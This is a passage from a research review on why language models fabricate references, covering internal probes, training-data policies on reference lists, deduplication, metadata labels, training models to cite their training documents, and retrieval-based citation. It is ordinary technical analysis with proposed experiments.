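Researchers could adapt the method of Ashuach and colleagues to references by asking two models for one paper on each of several thousand narrow topics. They would train probes on each model's hidden states just before it starts the reference, and test them on topics where one model names a real work and the other invents one. Both models would receive the same request, so its wording alone couldn't explain why only one of them failed. The style of the reference couldn't explain it either, because the reference wouldn't exist yet. If a model's own states predicted its inventions better than the other model's states did, that would be good evidence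 of self-knowledge.

The signal should also improve on the model's output probabilities, which are easy to obtain. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) applies the same standard to models that check their own answers. Finally, researchers would need to show that the signal can affect behavior, for example by changing the signal and seeing whether the model declines to give a reference. Obeso and colleagues cite work on names and other entities that found internal features that track whether a model has information about an entity and influence whether it answers or abstains.

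### Training models to act on the signal

A signal can be useful even if it isn't self-knowledge. Obeso and colleagues used their probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know" when the probe's score passed a threshold. Without this rule, the model attempted about 80% of short factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. A student who asked for references under such a rule would get a more reliable list that left out many real works.

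In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to the signal. Their probes scanned long answers by Gemma-3-12B for claims that were probably false. The system then prompted the model to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes scored how well it handled the claim. These scores formed part of the reward in reinforcement learning. They were computed from the original model's hidden states, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward by changing its own states.

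The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made later claims more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points of the reduction. The corrections themselves accounted for 13, and the other 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction. The prompts came from a collection that includes requests for citations, but the 58% figure covers factual claims of all kinds, so the effect on references could be larger or smaller. Most of the improvement depends on running the probes alongside the model, so someone using the trained model alone wouldn't get it.

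## Whether reference lists should be removed from training data, kept or rewritten

Developers can change the citation records in training text before a model learns to write references, whereas probes and follow-up questions can catch invented references only afterward. Some developers delete the reference lists from scholarly papers, some keep citations for the model to learn, and some replace them with a shorter record. Whether deleting the lists helps depends on why models invent references. Deletion should make the problem worse if the cause is too few copies of each record, but should reduce it if the cause is the format that the records share.

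### Deleting the lists

In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat reference lists as noise that distracts a model from a paper's scientific content. They assembled about 900 billion tokens of scientific books and papers and had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, clean the text in pieces of 1,024 characters. They told it to delete every reference list, whatever its format, along with tables of contents, author affiliations, web addresses and page numbers, but to keep citations in the running text, such as "(Smith, 2020)" or a number in brackets. The cleaned papers therefore contain citation markers without the reference lists they refer to.

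In *daVinci-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the cleaned books and papers to train a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch. They also classed reference lists as "structural noise".

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, also removed the citation markers, along with the references, so that the text would refer less often to material the model never receives. They used a model to reconstruct how each of 1.8 million arXiv papers might have been written. The resulting text has a writing request, a plan and some notes before each section, and the paper's own sections are copied word for word.

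Removing references comes close to a standard of honest sourcing, since a model has little basis for citing a work it has not read. But the papers' statements about earlier research stay in the text, so the model gets a lot of practice at describing other people's findings without naming a source.

Deleting bibliographies predates these three projects. Meta's researchers removed them from arXiv papers before training the first LLaMA models in 2023.

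### Citations as something to learn

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues designed Meta's Galactica (2022), a model for scientific work, to cite papers. In its training data, they rewrote each citation as the cited paper's title between two special tokens. A user could write a sentence, add the opening token and let the model complete the reference. Larger versions more often named the paper that the human author had cited, and they were less biased toward well-known papers.

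That test uses only sentences where a real citation belongs, and a model that has just received the token that opens a citation has to name a source. It doesn't measure how often the model would invent a source for a claim that has none. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, following complaints that it produced authoritative-looking text with false claims and invented references.

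In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) adapted Galactica's format for a medical model, which they made by training Llama 2 further on 48.1 billion tokens, nearly all of it medical text. They deleted author lists and bibliographies because these are structured differently from the main text and might make the model's prose less natural. They objected to ordinary citation markers because a model may learn to end sentences with reference numbers that point to nothing in particular. The same objection applies to the text that Qin and colleagues produced for *Data Darwinism*.

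Hernández Cano and colleagues replaced each citation marker with the cited paper's title, cut to at most 12 words, and the main author's surname. They call this a short summary of the paper. In their example, "[7]" becomes the first 12 words of a title about cancer incidence, followed by "Noone". They wanted to promote accurate citations, and they relied on automatic annotations to match each marker to a paper. Any wrong match would put a misattribution in the training data.

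### Effects on the format and on the number of copies

| Policy | Reference list | Marker in the text | Citation format left in papers | Copies of a cited work's record in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Kept | Kept | Full references with every field | One per citing paper |
| Delete the lists | Deleted | Kept | Markers that point to nothing | None |
| Delete lists and markers | Deleted | Deleted | None | None |
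| Rewrite the markers | Deleted | Replaced | A short title and one surname | One per mention |

Deleting reference lists removes the most copies from the most-cited works. A work cited by 3,000 papers in the corpus loses 3,000 entries. Zhong and colleagues found that the odds of a wrong author fell by about 35% with each doubling of a paper's citations. If the number of copies causes that relationship, removing nine-tenths of a work's copies would multiply the odds of a wrong author by about four, since (1/0.65)^(log₂ 10) ≈ 4.2. Recall could then become much less accurate for works near the thousand or so citations at which Niimi saw almost verbatim recall.

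Deleting reference lists from papers leaves citation records from the rest of the web in the training data. General web text made up 68.2% of the first 4 trillion tokens used to train the daVinci model and 55.4% of the next 2 trillion. The developers took this text from a collection that had been filtered by keeping or dropping whole documents, without editing them. A publisher's landing page, a CV or an online reference list that passed the filter would still have its citation records.

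A model trained this way could therefore learn the citation format from the web while seeing far fewer records of each work. The small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained learned shared patterns well before individual facts, so even a reduced number of records may be enough to teach the format. Partial deletion could then be worse than keeping or deleting all the records, because it removes copies that help the model recall works but still lets it learn the format. This is only an inference from the two views, but it suggests that a developer who wants to remove the format would also have to remove citation records from the web text.

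The short record used in rewriting has no year, volume, page range or DOI, so the model no longer practises filling in those fields when it trains on papers. Rewriting also puts a study's title beside each claim it supports, so an article that mentions the study four times contains four copies of the title instead of one. This might reduce misattribution as well as improve recall.

The rewritten format is also more uniform than a reference list. Every citation in it is filled in, so the model is never trained on an opening token followed by an admission that no source is known. The format view therefore gives no reason to expect a model trained on rewritten citations to abstain more often.

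Developers can also deliberately repeat some articles more than others. Hernández Cano and colleagues did this in one version of their corpus, using doctors' scores for features such as publication type, journal and recency. Guidelines and meta-analyses scored highest among publication types. Repeating an article also repeats every title it cites, so the titles of the works behind standard medical advice would gain the most copies.

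### How deduplication deletes records

Deduplication changes the number of copies even when a developer has no policy on references. For *Data Darwinism*, Qin and colleagues compared whole documents using MinHash, a method that estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. Their settings give each document 14 groups of eight hashed values, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match in any group. If s is the share of word sequences that the two have in common, then

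P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability of a match is about 5% when s is 0.5 and 92% when s is 0.8. Two papers with the same bibliography but different text will rarely match, so this step keeps both lists. A preprint and its published version will often match, and one of them is then deleted along with its reference list. The step removed 22% of the documents.

On web pages, the same settings could delete records of different works. Two landing pages from one journal might share 80% of their text, because the menus and notices are much longer than the record. The method would usually treat them as duplicates and keep one. For an obscure article, the deleted page might have held the only copy of its record.

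Passage-level deduplication instead searches for strings that recur anywhere in the corpus and deletes the repeats, so the minimum string length determines whether it removes individual records. The numbered reference to Agrawal and colleagues' paper shown earlier is about 180 characters long. Olmo 3's tool, which looks for strings of at least 500 bytes, would find that reference only if about three consecutive references recurred together in identical form. This happens when a research group reuses its bibliography. With a minimum of 150 bytes, a tool could find the reference on its own and delete all but one of the copies in that citation style. Copies in other styles would remain, because an exact match treats "A. Agrawal" and "Agrawal, Ayush" as different text.

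In the earlier example of a corpus with 1,000 citation occurrences, 300 works appear once and 100 works appear seven times. If deduplication left one copy of each, the repetition would be lost, and on the frequency view the model would recall the 100 familiar works as poorly as the 300 obscure ones. The singleton rate would rise from 30% to 100%, but the corpus would be missing no more works than before. The new rate would no longer estimate how many are missing, because that estimate requires a random sample.

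### What the reported gains measure

Qin and colleagues tested their cleaning by training a 3-billion-parameter model further on scientific text at different stages of processing. Text that they had only filtered gave a negligible gain over a mix with no scientific papers or books. Cleaned text gave an average gain of 0.38 points across more than 20 benchmarks. The gain rose to 1.36 points when they also had a model rewrite the papers to spell out their reasoning.

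Deleting the reference lists may have contributed some or none of the 0.38-point gain, because the cleaning model also repaired broken formulas, tables and words, and deleted contents pages and page headers. Cleaning also shrank the corpus by 20%, so a fixed number of training tokens would cover more papers.

The benchmarks also could not have detected a change in citations, so a model could gain 0.38 points on them while inventing more references than before. They include school science, mathematics and medical exam questions, plus multiple-choice questions generated from books and papers. The researchers discarded any generated questions that relied on material outside the question itself.

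The results for MEDITRON have the same limitation. The larger model, MEDITRON-70B, scored 70.2% on questions styled on the US medical licensing exam. The test closest to measuring honesty was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA's four categories related to health and science, MEDITRON-70B averaged 71.2%, compared with 54.8% for Llama-2-70B. Only MEDITRON-70B had extra medical training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the citation format. A model that knows more about nutrition may still be unable to name real papers on it.

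Xu and colleagues compared their reconstructed writing histories with the plain text of the same papers. Neither version had references, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of removing them. In 245 of the 2,940 writing tasks in their benchmark, the model has to outline a literature review without being given any sources. Researchers could count the invented references in those answers, alongside the existing scores for writing quality and for meeting a checklist.

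### Labels that name a document's source

Bibliographic information can also go before a document to label its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed the website's domain name, such as Wikipedia's, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

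The method trains the model to use a source label but not to write one. If c is the label and x₁, …, xₙ are the document's tokens, the training loss is

−∑ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which has no term for predicting c. Gao and colleagues left that term out because including it had slightly lowered benchmark scores in early tests. Citing needs the reverse probability, p(c | x), which is the probability of a source given a piece of text. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) · p(c). A researcher could therefore use such a model to rank a supplied list of websites as possible sources for a passage. But a user who simply asked the model for a source would not get the benefit of that calculation.

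Labels can help without naming a real source. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score was again 56.7, apparently because the strings still showed which documents belonged together. They also found that putting a made-up address for a quiz website before a question improved the model's answers on common-knowledge tests.

Later studies give conflicting results about which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested full web addresses, scores for educational quality, and categories of topic and format. Only web addresses sped up training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. The advantage appeared when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8 against 46.7) but almost vanished when it included none (46.9 against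 46.7). Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' 90/10 schedule, perhaps because they used different data and evaluation software.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that other labels can also speed up training if they are fine-grained. Citation records are very fine-grained, so they might work too, although combining two useful kinds of label gave no extra benefit.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found this with artificial languages. The researchers generated sentences from 32 grammars, each with five levels and one of two possible sets of rules at each level. Half of the training sentences had a label naming the rules used at some or all of the levels. The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence without a label and checked whether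 it completed the sentence grammatically.

| Levels named in the label | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no label) | 81.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed labels could not infer from five tokens which grammar applied. With 50 tokens, they did about as well as the model trained without labels. A request for references often gives little more than a topic, so a similar weakness could make the references worse. These grammars are much simpler than real text, but Fan and colleagues' results also suggest that labels help only with longer prompts.

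None of these studies tested whether the models could cite. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it describes a large model that was at first trained to predict a label as well as the text that followed it, and the label gave the text's type, language, domain and source. But because the label comes first, the model learns how common each source is and what text tends to follow it. To learn to name the source of a claim, the model would have to predict the label after the text.

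*Beyond URLs* reports that labels placed after the text can also speed up training, with 80 billion tokens matching the results of standard training on 100 billion. Those labels gave domains and quality scores, but researchers who want models to cite their training documents have put document identifiers in the same position.

### An experiment on reference lists

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains matched models on data with reference lists removed, kept or rewritten and counts the references each model invents. Audits of existing models can't isolate the effect of reference lists because those models differ in many other ways. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser calls the composition of training data the most direct candidate explanation for why some models invent more references than others. The models with the lowest rates of invented references also favored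 open-access works most strongly. Naser notes that training on open papers might make citations more accurate, or might only make models more likely to cite open papers.

A direct test would train models on four versions of one corpus.

| Version | Scholarly papers | Web pages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Lists and markers intact | Unchanged |
| Removed from papers | Lists and markers deleted | Unchanged |
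| Removed everywhere | Lists and markers deleted | Citation records deleted |
| Rewritten | Lists deleted, markers replaced by title and surname | Unchanged |

Comparing the first two versions would test the policy that developers use. Comparing the second and third would show whether the records left on the web matter. The researchers would use ordinary prose to keep the versions equal in length, as in the earlier design for testing the format view. They would train three models on each of the four versions, all with the same settings, to see how much the results vary by chance.

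This would take a moderate amount of compute. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model like Fan and colleagues', with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Twelve such models would take about 1.1 × 10²², roughly half the number used to train MEDITRON-70B on its medical text.

The base models that Qin and colleagues trained for *Data Darwinism* are a stronger starting point. They have 3 and 7 billion parameters and were trained without scientific books and papers. However, their training data includes 4.28 trillion tokens of web text, which probably contains many citation records, so they would be unsuitable for the version with records removed everywhere.

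Small models recall few records, so the researchers should choose target works that vary widely in how often they appear. They would count the copies of each work's record in each version, allowing for different citation styles. They would then describe the work's main finding in a sentence and ask the model to cite it, with permission to decline. If n is the number of copies, they could fit

log odds(invented reference) = a + b · log(1 + n)

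with a separate value of a for each version of the corpus. The frequency view predicts about the same a in all four versions, and the format view predicts the highest a for the models trained on intact lists.

**Fabrication.** The researchers would also ask the models for references on general topics and search by hand for any that an index did not contain. Chen and colleagues got about 12,000 references from each model, but these covered only 50 topics, and references on the same topic tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation within a topic were 0.1, those 12,000 references would be worth only about 480 independent ones, while the same number spread over 500 topics would be worth about 3,600. Adding topics would therefore help much more than adding styles. The prompt should ask for "up to" a number of references, so that the model can give fewer.

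A model could avoid inventing sources by never citing anything. The researchers would therefore measure how often each model declines to cite a described work that doesn't exist, and how often it declines when the work appears many times in its training corpus. All the models would need the same brief post-training to follow the test instructions. The researchers could run this post-training once with a reward for declining when unsure and once without, which would also test the post-training view.

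*GhostCite* includes a prompt that asks a model whether a given title, author list, year and venue belong to a real publication. The model answers true or false and then gives a short reason. Researchers could treat the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence and compute the same calibration error that Kim and colleagues reported for *HALLMARK*. They should use references that the model wrote itself instead of altered records.

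If the frequency view is right, removing lists from papers should make models invent more references, most of all for well-known works. If the format view is right, models should invent the fewest references and decline most often when records are removed everywhere. If the four versions give similar results and the reward for declining makes a large difference, developers would do better to change post-training than to clean reference lists.

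## Whether a model can learn to cite the documents it was trained on

Galactica learned to name the works that its training papers cited. Developers can also train a model for internal citation, in which it names the training document itself by an identifier such as a title.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) argue for teaching models to cite the documents they were trained on. Models acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, but ordinary pretraining doesn't teach them which document a fact came from. A system that retrieves documents can cite them, but nothing guarantees that the model relied on them rather than on its memory. A citation to a training document would show where the knowledge came from, so a reader could check it and a developer could trace an error to its source. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang,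 Chen and colleagues (2025) add that such a model could still cite when search is unavailable and wouldn't have to read retrieved text for every question.

When a model cites a document it was trained on, the citation implies both that the document supports the answer and that the model learned the answer from it. The experiments mostly measure whether the document supports the answer.

### Identifiers in invented biographies

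Khalifa and colleagues generated 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document gave facts about two to four people, such as their employers and birthplaces, and no fact appeared in more than one document. Each document also had an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, joined in random order. For example, a document about people named Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin had the identifier bro-goo-aus-joh. When asked where Lora Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and give that identifier.

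The researchers took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it further on several versions of these documents. The identifier came at the start of each document in one version, at the end in another, and after every sentence in a third. They then tuned the model on questions, answers and identifiers from half of the documents and tested it on the other half, which had been included in the further training but not in the tuning.

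When the identifier appeared only once in each document, at the start or the end, the model cited the test documents poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that an identifier at the end teaches the model to produce it after a whole document, whereas a question contains only one fact. Putting the identifier after every sentence worked much better. Hits@1, the share of correctly answered questions for which the model's first-choice identifier was right, reached 47.3%. But the repeated identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

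Another version kept a single identifier at the end of each document and taught the model to answer, recite the rest of the document, and then give the identifier. This also produced reasonable citations and did less harm to the model's predictions, but the answers took longer to generate.

When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, Hits@1 fell to 39.8%, but the model answered 95.9% of questions correctly, up from 88.8%. Hits@1 covers only the questions answered correctly, so it exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of identifier. The model got both the answer and the citation right for about 42% of all questions with the surname identifiers and 38% with the random ones.

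The random numbers also help rule out the possibility that the model was only matching surnames. Each question names a person, so a model could guess an identifier containing that person's surname, and most of the top guesses that Khalifa and colleagues print do contain it. A surname alone could rarely identify the right document, because there were only 557 surnames and each appeared in roughly 500 documents. When the identifiers were random numbers, the model had no surname to match and still chose correctly about 40% of the time.

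The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents made its answers more accurate but did not improve its citations.

### Passive and active indexing

Real documents are longer than these biographies and state their facts less predictably. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, arXiv papers and RepliQA, a collection of invented documents that the models could not have seen in their original pretraining. (The figures here come from the revised version of their paper.) They identified each document by its title and had a language model write a new title where one was missing or duplicated.

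A model learns to cite papers by title much more easily than by number. In a preliminary test, Huang and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model the text of scientific papers and had it rank the possible identifiers for each. It put the right one first 53.3% of the time when the identifiers were titles, but only 2.0% of the time when they were numbers that encoded the paper's topic. A DOI is closer to a number than to a title, so a model may need far more training to cite by DOI than by title.

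In passive indexing, one of the main methods, the model trains on the text of each document followed by its title. For example, the text of the Wikipedia article on the film director Jack Arnold is followed by "Jack Arnold (director)". Long documents are split into pieces of 768 tokens, each followed by the title. The model has to infer that the title can serve as a citation for any fact in the text.

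Active indexing adds synthetic questions and answers in two directions. The forward direction goes from the title to the facts. A language model picks out names and other important items in an article and writes questions that mention both the item and the title. One question asks how the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* is connected to Arnold's career as described in "Jack Arnold (director)", and the answer explains that he directed several episodes.

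The backward direction goes from the facts to the title. A search program finds related passages in two to four documents, and a language model writes a question that requires combining them. Each claim in the answer ends with the title of the document that supports it. For the article on Jack Arnold, the question might be which film directors of the 1950s also worked in television. The answer's sentence about Arnold would end with "Jack Arnold (director)".

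Huang and colleagues' forward example wrongly dates *Alias Smith and Jones* to the 1950s. The series ran from 1971 to 1973. The generator probably inferred the date from the article's statement that Arnold's television career began in 1955. The training text therefore attributes to the article a false claim that it probably doesn't make. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic text may contain such errors.

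Active indexing added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the length of the original corpus. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took 320 GPU hours with active indexing, compared with 43 with passive indexing.

### How often the citations were right

The table gives citation precision for Qwen2.5 models and GPT-4.1. "Tuning only" means the model learned to answer with citations but had no further training on the documents.

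| Source of the questions | 7B, tuning only | 7B, passive | 7B, active | 14B, active | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 40.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| arXiv papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| RepliQA | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | 30.8% | – |

Passive indexing had little effect, while active indexing raised the 7-billion-parameter model's precision on arXiv questions from 2.4% to 32.6%. The gain on Wikipedia questions was smaller, from 24.1% to 30.9%, partly because the model could already cite Wikipedia without indexing. A Wikipedia article's title is usually the name of its subject, so a model can often guess the title from the question.

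Larger models benefited more from active indexing, but size alone did not help. On RepliQA, passive indexing gave a precision of 1.8% at 3 billion parameters, 2.4% at 7 billion and 2.0% at 14 billion.

GPT-4.1 gave much better answers than the smaller models. On arXiv questions, it scored 93.0 for correctness, compared with 66.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model with active indexing, but its citation precision was zero. This is not a fair test of GPT-4.1's ability to cite, because it received three examples in its prompt and no training on the corpus, and it could not have known the titles that another model had written for the benchmark. For arXiv questions, a citation counted as correct only if it named the paper the question came from, so citing another paper that reported the same fact would have counted as wrong.

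Active indexing on RepliQA alone also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions outside the benchmark, from 56.0% to 50.5%. Accuracy fell almost as far, to 50.8%, after training on the same documents without titles, so the narrow range of the text was probably the main cause.

### More repetition without better citations

Huang and colleagues also tested whether repeating the same text and titles more often would help. They gave 7-billion-parameter models different kinds of prompts about RepliQA documents and measured how often the models ranked the right title first.

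| Training | Full document | Part of the document | Question and correct answer | Question and model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive indexing | 27.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Passive indexing, more repetition | 74.6% | 10.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 72.8% | 66.4% | 54.2% |

With more repetition, the model became much better at giving a document's title after its full text, but its accuracy at citing the document for an answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, meaning that the model learned the training text too literally.

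The fall may be due to chance. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 test items, so the number of correct citations would have fallen from 39 to 30. The share of cases with the right title among the model's top ten rose slightly, from 19.6% to 22.4%. It is safer to conclude that much better memorization did not clearly improve citation.

This limits what the frequency view can explain. More copies made the title easier to recall, but only when the prompt contained the text that came before the title in training. People who ask for a reference don't supply the full text of the work.

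A famous paper's record appears in more varied surroundings than these titles did, after many different sentences and in several citation styles. The relationship Zhong and colleagues found between citation counts and accuracy may therefore depend on variety as well as the number of copies. If so, bibliographic boilerplate would do little to help a model cite, because it provides many copies in nearly the same surroundings. This is an inference from a test of document titles, and nobody tested full citation records this way.

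Huang and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased facts without giving them questions to practise using the titles. This method performed worse than active indexing, so the models seem to need both varied wording and practice at citing.

However, active indexing used synthetic questions that covered the whole corpus, including the documents behind the test questions. Khalifa and colleagues withheld this advantage from their model. Some of the synthetic questions may have closely resembled the test questions, so the 54.2% doesn't show how well a model could cite a document after training on its text alone.

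### Real titles and wrong documents

At each step of writing a citation, both studies allowed the models only tokens that could continue an identifier from the training corpus. Huang and colleagues could not impose this limit on GPT-4.1. The restricted models could not fabricate a reference, whatever they had learned, so their results measure only misattribution.

Even with active indexing, between 67% and 76% of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were wrong, depending on the source of the questions. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because Huang and colleagues found that 7% of their best 7-billion-parameter model's answers on RepliQA cited a document that supported the answer but was not the expected one.

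Many of the wrong citations look reasonable. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to technology, a model answered that the city provided subsidized smartphones and free workshops. It cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", a real document in the corpus that does not support the claim. The right document had "Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives" in its title. Restricting a model to real titles prevents it from inventing titles but can leave errors like this one, which are harder to catch.

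The model had learned some real connections between facts and documents, rather than simply picking the title most similar to the question. For more than 90% of RepliQA questions, at least one other title was closer in meaning to the question and answer than the correct one. Precision was 55.9% when the correct title was among the closest and still about 40% when many other titles were closer, so the model also used the wording of titles where that helped.

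Huang and colleagues did not test whether the model could abstain when it did not know the source. On the arXiv questions, citation precision (32.6%) and recall (33.6%) were almost equal. If the model had often left out doubtful citations, precision should have been noticeably higher than recall. If each correct citation earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, as in the scoring by Kalai and colleagues at a threshold of 0.5, the model would average about −0.35 points per citation and would score higher by citing nothing.

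The RepliQA model ranked the right title among its top ten for 88.4% of its own answers, so the ranking contained some useful information that the first choice alone did not. Researchers could check whether the probability the model assigned to its first title was calibrated, and whether the model would decline to cite when no document in the corpus answered the question.

### Whether the cited document taught the model the answer

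Even a citation that supports an answer may not point to where the model learned it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million passages of web text. They used keyword search to find passages related to each fact. They also estimated which passages had most influenced the model's answer by comparing how training on a passage and training on the answer would change the model's weights.

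To check the estimates, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. Passages chosen for influence raised its probability by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for those found by keyword search. But keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Its top ten results included such a passage for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method.

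For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage ranked most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. A citation to Shumye's biography would support the answer but mislead readers about how the model reached it.

Chang and colleagues found that the passages that influenced a model's answer stated the relevant fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, but some influential passages still didn't state it. Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing makes the document that influenced an answer more likely to be the one that supports it, because the model is trained on each fact together with the title of its source. Their benchmark can't confirm this because it measures whether a document supports an answer, not whether it influenced the model.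 The Qwen models had probably learned many of the Wikipedia facts before the experiment began, so a cited document could support an answer that the model had learned elsewhere.

The invented biographies give better evidence about where the model learned a fact. Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from reordered copies, so a correct citation named the only place the model could have learned it. In ordinary training data, hundreds of pages may state the same fact, and no single title would fully account for how the model learned it.

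### Citing from memory or from retrieved documents

Huang and colleagues compared internal citation with external citation, in which the model received five retrieved documents along with the question. They varied retrieval quality by mixing results from a search that compares texts by meaning with results from a keyword search, which performed worse on this benchmark. They also built two hybrids. The joint hybrid was trained to use its memory and the retrieved documents together. The fallback hybrid answered from the retrieved documents unless it classified them as insufficient, in which case it used the joint method.

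The table shows the share of RepliQA answers that were correct. It doesn't measure the accuracy of citations.

| Method | Good retrieval | Poor retrieval (80% keyword results) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Retrieved documents only | 62.2% | 19.8% |
| Joint hybrid | 59.2% | 36.1% |
| Fallback hybrid | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| Best possible choice between memory and retrieval | 70.5% | 41.8% |

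When retrieval was good, answering from the retrieved documents alone gave almost twice as many correct answers as answering from memory alone, and the fallback hybrid added only 0.3 percentage points. Memory was useful mainly when retrieval was poor. Huang and colleagues report a broadly similar pattern for citation quality: internal citation did better when retrieval was poor, and external citation did better when it was good.

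The last row shows what a system could achieve if it always chose the better of the two answers. With good retrieval, memory alone was right and retrieval alone was wrong for 8.3% of questions. The fallback hybrid answered only 6% of those questions correctly, because it nearly always followed the retrieved documents. A better confidence estimate could help it choose when to answer from memory.

Huang and colleagues estimate that the retrieval method needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question as internal citation. But with internal citation, a developer would have to train the model again to add new documents, whereas with retrieval, they could add them to the search index.

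### Other trials and the problem of scale

Published experiments on internal citation are much smaller than the training of a leading model. Huang and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and used up to 390 million tokens of original text, while Olmo 3's training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as many.

Results with active indexing suggest that citing gets harder as a corpus grows. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method had a citation precision of 46.7% on RepliQA when it trained on those documents alone, but only 24.4% when it trained on the full mix. A larger corpus gives the model more titles to confuse. The amount of synthetic text per document may also have differed between the two experiments, so corpus size may not explain the whole drop.

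Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the task easier in *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*. They treated a large group of documents as one source, because a single document contains too little text. Their models learned to insert invisible characters that identified who had provided the relevant training data. In one test, each field of research on arXiv counted as a provider. Accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell from 77.4% with 10 providers to 63.2% with 50.

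In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to name the dataset behind an answer. With five datasets, the models named the correct one about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, without access to the larger models' memory, did so about 98% of the time. Subject and style may be enough to tell a medical dataset from one about fictional authors, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that the models remembered their sources. Mo and colleagues also tried separate labels for 199 fictional authors, but leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources.

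Another approach is to find the source after the model has answered. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked questions about them, some in disguised or indirect wording. A separate program then ranked the articles by how likely each was to support the answer. It placed a correct article in its top ten 52.2% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary text search. The model doesn't have to learn to cite, but the program needs a copy of the documents, so outsiders could not use it on a training corpus that a developer keeps secret.

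## Whether training on retrieved sources makes citations reliable and calibrated

A language model with a search tool can look a source up instead of recalling it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Deep research agents search many times before writing a report. In some other systems, the model answers first, and a program then looks for sources that agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such citations cannot reflect how the model reached its answer.

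A citation to a retrieved source can still fail in four ways. The work may not exist, its record may contain errors, the work may not support the claim, or the model may have answered from parametric memory and added the source afterward. Developers have mostly trained models to avoid the third failure.

### Training with human raters

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to browse the web using text commands to search, follow links and quote passages. Whenever the model quoted a passage, the system saved it with the page's title and domain. When the model stopped browsing, it received the question and the saved passages and wrote an answer that cited the passages by number.

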